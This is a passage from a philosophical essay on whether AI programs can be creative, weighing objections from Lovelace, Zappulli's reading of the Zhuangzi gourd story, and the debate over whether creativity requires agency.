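A program's low-level rules also don't settle how we should describe what it does. The chips that ran AlphaGo followed instructions to add and multiply, and none of those instructions was to play a shoulder hit on the fifth line. If we want to know why AlphaGo chose a move, a list of multiplications is less useful than being told that it tried the alternatives and they did worse. Human thought may have mechanical parts as well. The mathematician Henri Poincaré pictured the unconscious as a kind of automaton that runs through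 combinations of ideas. Even if his own mind worked that way, that would give us no reason to think he wasn't creative.

The same reply applies to Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer designed by Charles Babbage, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". Halina answers that modern systems learn much of what guides them, so they don't act only on rules that engineers wrote by hand.

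Hertzmann thinks the comparison with people is misleading. He argues that human minds and current programs differ at almost every level, so saying that we are "just computers" confuses two notions of computing. A helicopter can hover like a hummingbird, but it is a poor model of how the bird works. This is another reason not to infer the process claim from a program's success. But just as the helicopter still hovers, a program might be creative even if it worked quite differently from a person.

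### The giant gourd

A different objection is that programs lack bodies. In *Chinese philosophy exposes the limits of AI creativity*, Zappulli draws on the *Zhuangzi*, a Chinese text that took shape late in the Warring States period (475–221 BCE). In one story, a king gives Huizi a gourd that weighs more than 100 pounds. Huizi tries to store water in it but can't lift it. He splits it to make a ladle, but the ladle is too big to dip into anything, so he destroys it. His friend Zhuangzi asks why he didn't make the gourd into a vessel and float on the rivers and lakes.

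Huizi searched only among the uses his society had taught him. Zhuangzi stopped thinking of the gourd as a water container and thought of floating it on the water instead. Zappulli connects this with the book's description of reality as a "big clump". The world has its own structure, but we can carve it up in different ways, as people see different things in the same inkblot. On this account, creativity is an ability, rooted in perception, to see reality in new ways. Zappulli concludes that creativity requires a living body that interacts with the world and tries out different ways of grasping it, and that genuine creativity is therefore beyond AI.

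The gourd is a good example of a change of representation, but the conclusion about living bodies doesn't follow from it. Handling things can show us where an old description fails, as when Huizi discovered the problem by trying to lift the gourd. But Euler could start counting bridges instead of tracing routes without touching a bridge. Zappulli might reply that Euler's abilities grew out of years of living in a body, but we would still need an argument that they couldn't develop any other way. A robot could also try to lift a gourd and fail, so Zappulli would have to explain what being alive adds.

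Zappulli also contrasts human creativity with language models, which combine tokens they already have, but most poets also combine words they already have. How they arrive at a particular combination is what matters, and we can't learn that from the fact that the parts are old.

### Could we drop the agency condition?

Psychologists generally leave agency out of their definitions of creativity. Some philosophers go further and call nature creative. The art theorist Rudolf Arnheim called the way a tree arranges its branches creative, and Boden has said the same of evolution.

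Critics of the view that creativity requires agency have a new argument, based on the spread of generative AI, programs that produce text, pictures or music. They have searched large collections of books and news articles and found that writers increasingly apply the word "creative" to these programs. They argue that if competent speakers do this while believing that the programs have no intentions, then agency can't be part of what the word means.

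Stokes and Paul, in *Computer creativity is a matter of agency*, say instead that people are understandably reluctant to call even beautiful AI artworks creative, because real creativity expresses agency. They wrote this in 2021, before most people had used a program of this kind, and people may use the word differently now.

Defenders of the condition can also argue that people who call AI creative are treating it as if it had a mind. A 2022 survey by Caterina Moruzzi is consistent with this. People rated artificial agents lower than humans for both agency and creativity, and the two ratings tended to go together. But the argument can't apply to everyone who calls AI creative, because some philosophers do so while explicitly denying that it has intentions.

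Searches of this kind can suggest, but not prove, that usage is changing, and they are weaker evidence about what people mean. A journalist who writes about "creative AI" may just mean software for designers, and a company may call its product creative to sell it. Even if the word is losing its connection with agency, Paul and Stokes may have been right about how people used it before. People may also use the equivalent words differently in other languages.

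The critics' other argument is about what we use the concept of creativity for. They suggest that when we call someone creative, we are inferring an ability to keep producing new and valuable things in a way that isn't random. Intentions matter because they are evidence of this ability. If a painter says what she will attempt, succeeds, and can explain how she did it, we have good reason to think she could do something similar again. But there can be other evidence, such as a long record of success or a habit of adapting when something goes wrong.

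This explains the dark room well, because one lucky painting gives us no reason to expect another. It can also explain people who succeed only once. Emily Brontë published only one novel, *Wuthering Heights*, but writing it took many good decisions, so we can infer that she could have written another. It also weakens the argument from praise, since we can approve of an ability without thinking that whoever has it deserves credit.

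The wind is a harder case. It makes new and beautiful dunes year after year, so it has a record of success. The critics could say that the wind has no goal and doesn't do anything differently when a dune turns out ugly. That is probably right, but it means creativity requires something close to agency after all. The dispute is then about how much agency creativity needs, and whether a system can have goals in the relevant sense without being conscious.

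Helliwell's *Creativity, Agency, and AI* argues that the usual case against creative AI is less straightforward than it looks. The usual case is that creativity requires agency, agency requires intentional action, and intentional action requires mental states that machines may not have. The step from agency to mental states is a weak point, because something that pursues a goal and adapts to obstacles might count as an agent on a less demanding definition.

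### Is this only a dispute about a word?

If two people agree about every step by which a program reached an idea but disagree about whether the program is creative, their dispute is about the word "creative". Hertzmann partly accepts this. He says that computers have been creative for decades if we care only about useful new results, but he is asking whether they are creative in something like the way people are.

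Other disagreements are about facts. We can test whether a program adapts its work after criticism, or whether it detects when a change of rules makes its idea unworkable. Finding out whether the program is conscious is much harder, but the answer doesn't depend on how we define "creative".

Which meaning of creativity is more useful depends on why we are asking. A company that wants another good design needs to know whether the source of the last one can produce more, but it may not need to know who deserves credit. A jury awarding a prize for creativity has to consider credit, and it would be odd to give the prize to someone who made the work by flailing about in a dark room.

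The agency condition is irrelevant to the sufficiency claim, which is only about results. It doesn't refute the process claim either, because a poet who tries and rejects rhymes is searching, and is also an agent who wants to write a poem and knows what the words mean.

The reduction claim is more vulnerable. If creativity requires an agent, and a search can run without one, then creativity is more than search. A defender can reject the agent requirement or limit the reduction claim to what happens in a creator's mind. In the limited version, the requirement concerns who is searching and why, and doesn't add another mental operation. Similarly, a lie and an honest mistake can consist of the same sentence but differ in what the speaker believes and intends, and we don't need a separate theory of grammar to explain the lie.

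This reply answers the simpler version of the agency condition, which requires only that the result come from intentional action and not by accident. It is less convincing against Gaut's fuller version, which also requires understanding and evaluation, because those are things a mind does. Simon could describe understanding as having a good representation and heuristics, and evaluation as applying a goal test. That may be enough to account for a composer like Straus, but it leaves open how Schoenberg evaluated his own music.
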